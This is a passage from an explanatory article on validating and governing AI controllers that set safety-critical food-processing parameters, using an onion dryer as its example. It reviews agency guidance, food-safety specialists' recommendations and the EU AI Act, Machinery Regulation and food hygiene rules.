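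The agencies suggest testing the system first on separate test equipment, then in a realistic setup with real hardware, and only then in production. They also advise buyers to secure control over when AI features are switched off, and the vendor's promise to disclose any sign that the AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A dryer's owner would want both in the contract, since the supplier may first discover a fault at another customer's plant.

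The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control, because AI can produce plausible but false information. A language-model agent in a food plant could still propose dryer settings within a range that separate logic enforces, because people would already have decided what is safe. But lowering the minimum humidity from 140 g to 130 g would be a safety decision.

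The guidance is voluntary and based on expert judgement, not trials. Its named contributors include an oil company, a network-equipment maker and several cybersecurity firms, but no food company. Its definition of safety covers physical harm from industrial systems but does not mention under-processed food. Language models have also become much more capable since the guidance was published, so its advice on them deserves testing.

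### What food-safety specialists recommend

Several food-safety specialists argued in 2026 that AI should meet the standards of any other safety control. Muriki, a food safety and quality assurance manager, argues in *Trust, but verify* that AI doing the job of a critical control point needs to be validated like one. She is writing about cameras that inspect products for defects. In IFT's *Beyond the AI Hype*, Willette Crawford, a consultant who helped write US preventive-control rules at FDA, says companies should validate algorithms much as they validate processes. She also wants them to keep monitoring performance afterwards, because models drift and operations change. She expects regulators to ask for records of overrides and changes, and for the name of whoever is accountable.

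IFT's *Can AI Improve Food Safety?* describes two common ways to validate a predictive model: testing it on historical data, and running it alongside existing monitoring to compare its predictions with what happens. Both work well for software that predicts contamination, because the prediction does not affect whether contamination occurs. They work less well for a controller. The onion dryer's historical records cover only the settings people chose, so they cannot show how many bacteria would have survived at the AI's settings. Running the controller alongside the operators shows which settings it would choose, but the plant still has to test those settings on the dryer.

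Hal King, a former food-safety director at the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, told the magazine that AI alone should not make any decision that may affect food safety, and that he knew of no business that allowed it. Taken literally, this would bar an AI controller from setting any temperature or humidity that matters for safety. Letting people set the permitted range and the AI choose within it would be more workable. Canners have long accepted a similar arrangement with conventional software that corrects a retort during a cook.

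Jeff Varcoe, head of quality assurance and food safety at the food maker J.M. Smucker, compares AI to a more advanced form of statistical process control and wants companies to decide in advance how they will respond to its warnings. Companies also have a legal reason to do this. Shawn Stevens, a food-industry lawyer, warns that an AI alert can establish that a company knew about a risk, which increases its liability exposure if it does nothing. In the onion plant, an ignored alarm about falling humidity could become evidence against the company. Bill Marler, the lawyer who wrote about the Castleberry's outbreak, says a manufacturer whose food causes harm is liable whether or not it used AI.

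These recommendations come from people with long experience of food plants, but they are opinions about AI in general, mostly software that detects problems. None of the specialists presents a trial of a controller that changes process settings. Martin Wiedmann, a food-safety professor at Cornell University, cautions that predictive models aren't yet reliable enough to work alone as warning systems, partly because contamination is rare in the data. A controller trained on a plant's records has a similar problem, because a well-run dryer produces very little under-treated onion for it to learn from.

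### Whether EU law on AI and machinery applies

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, but none of those duties applies to a food plant's controller yet. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* gives the amended start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products under EU safety legislation.

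Even then, many food controllers will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in food factories. A controller could also be high-risk if it counts as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine that needs outside assessment. An optimiser that chooses setpoints above an independent cut-off would probably not qualify, because the cut-off performs the safety function, but software that replaced the cut-off probably would. If the onion dryer has no cut-off, its status is uncertain, because a bad setting could make customers ill but it is unclear whether harm that reaches people through food would count.

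The amendment may affect the answer. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that it has been in force since 27 July 2026 and clarifies the scope of safety components and how the Act fits with other legislation. A company selling AI-controlled dryers in Europe would need to check how the amended text applies to machinery.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It may therefore apply to a learning safety device sooner than the AI Act does. Its duties fall mainly on the machine's manufacturer, but a plant that substantially modifies a dryer can take them on.

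A European plant already has a more direct duty under the EU's 2004 food hygiene regulation, which requires food businesses to review their HACCP procedures whenever they modify the product, the process or any step. The regulation applies to the onion dryer with or without AI, but it does not specify whether a controller that moves from 150 g to 140 g of water vapour has modified the process.
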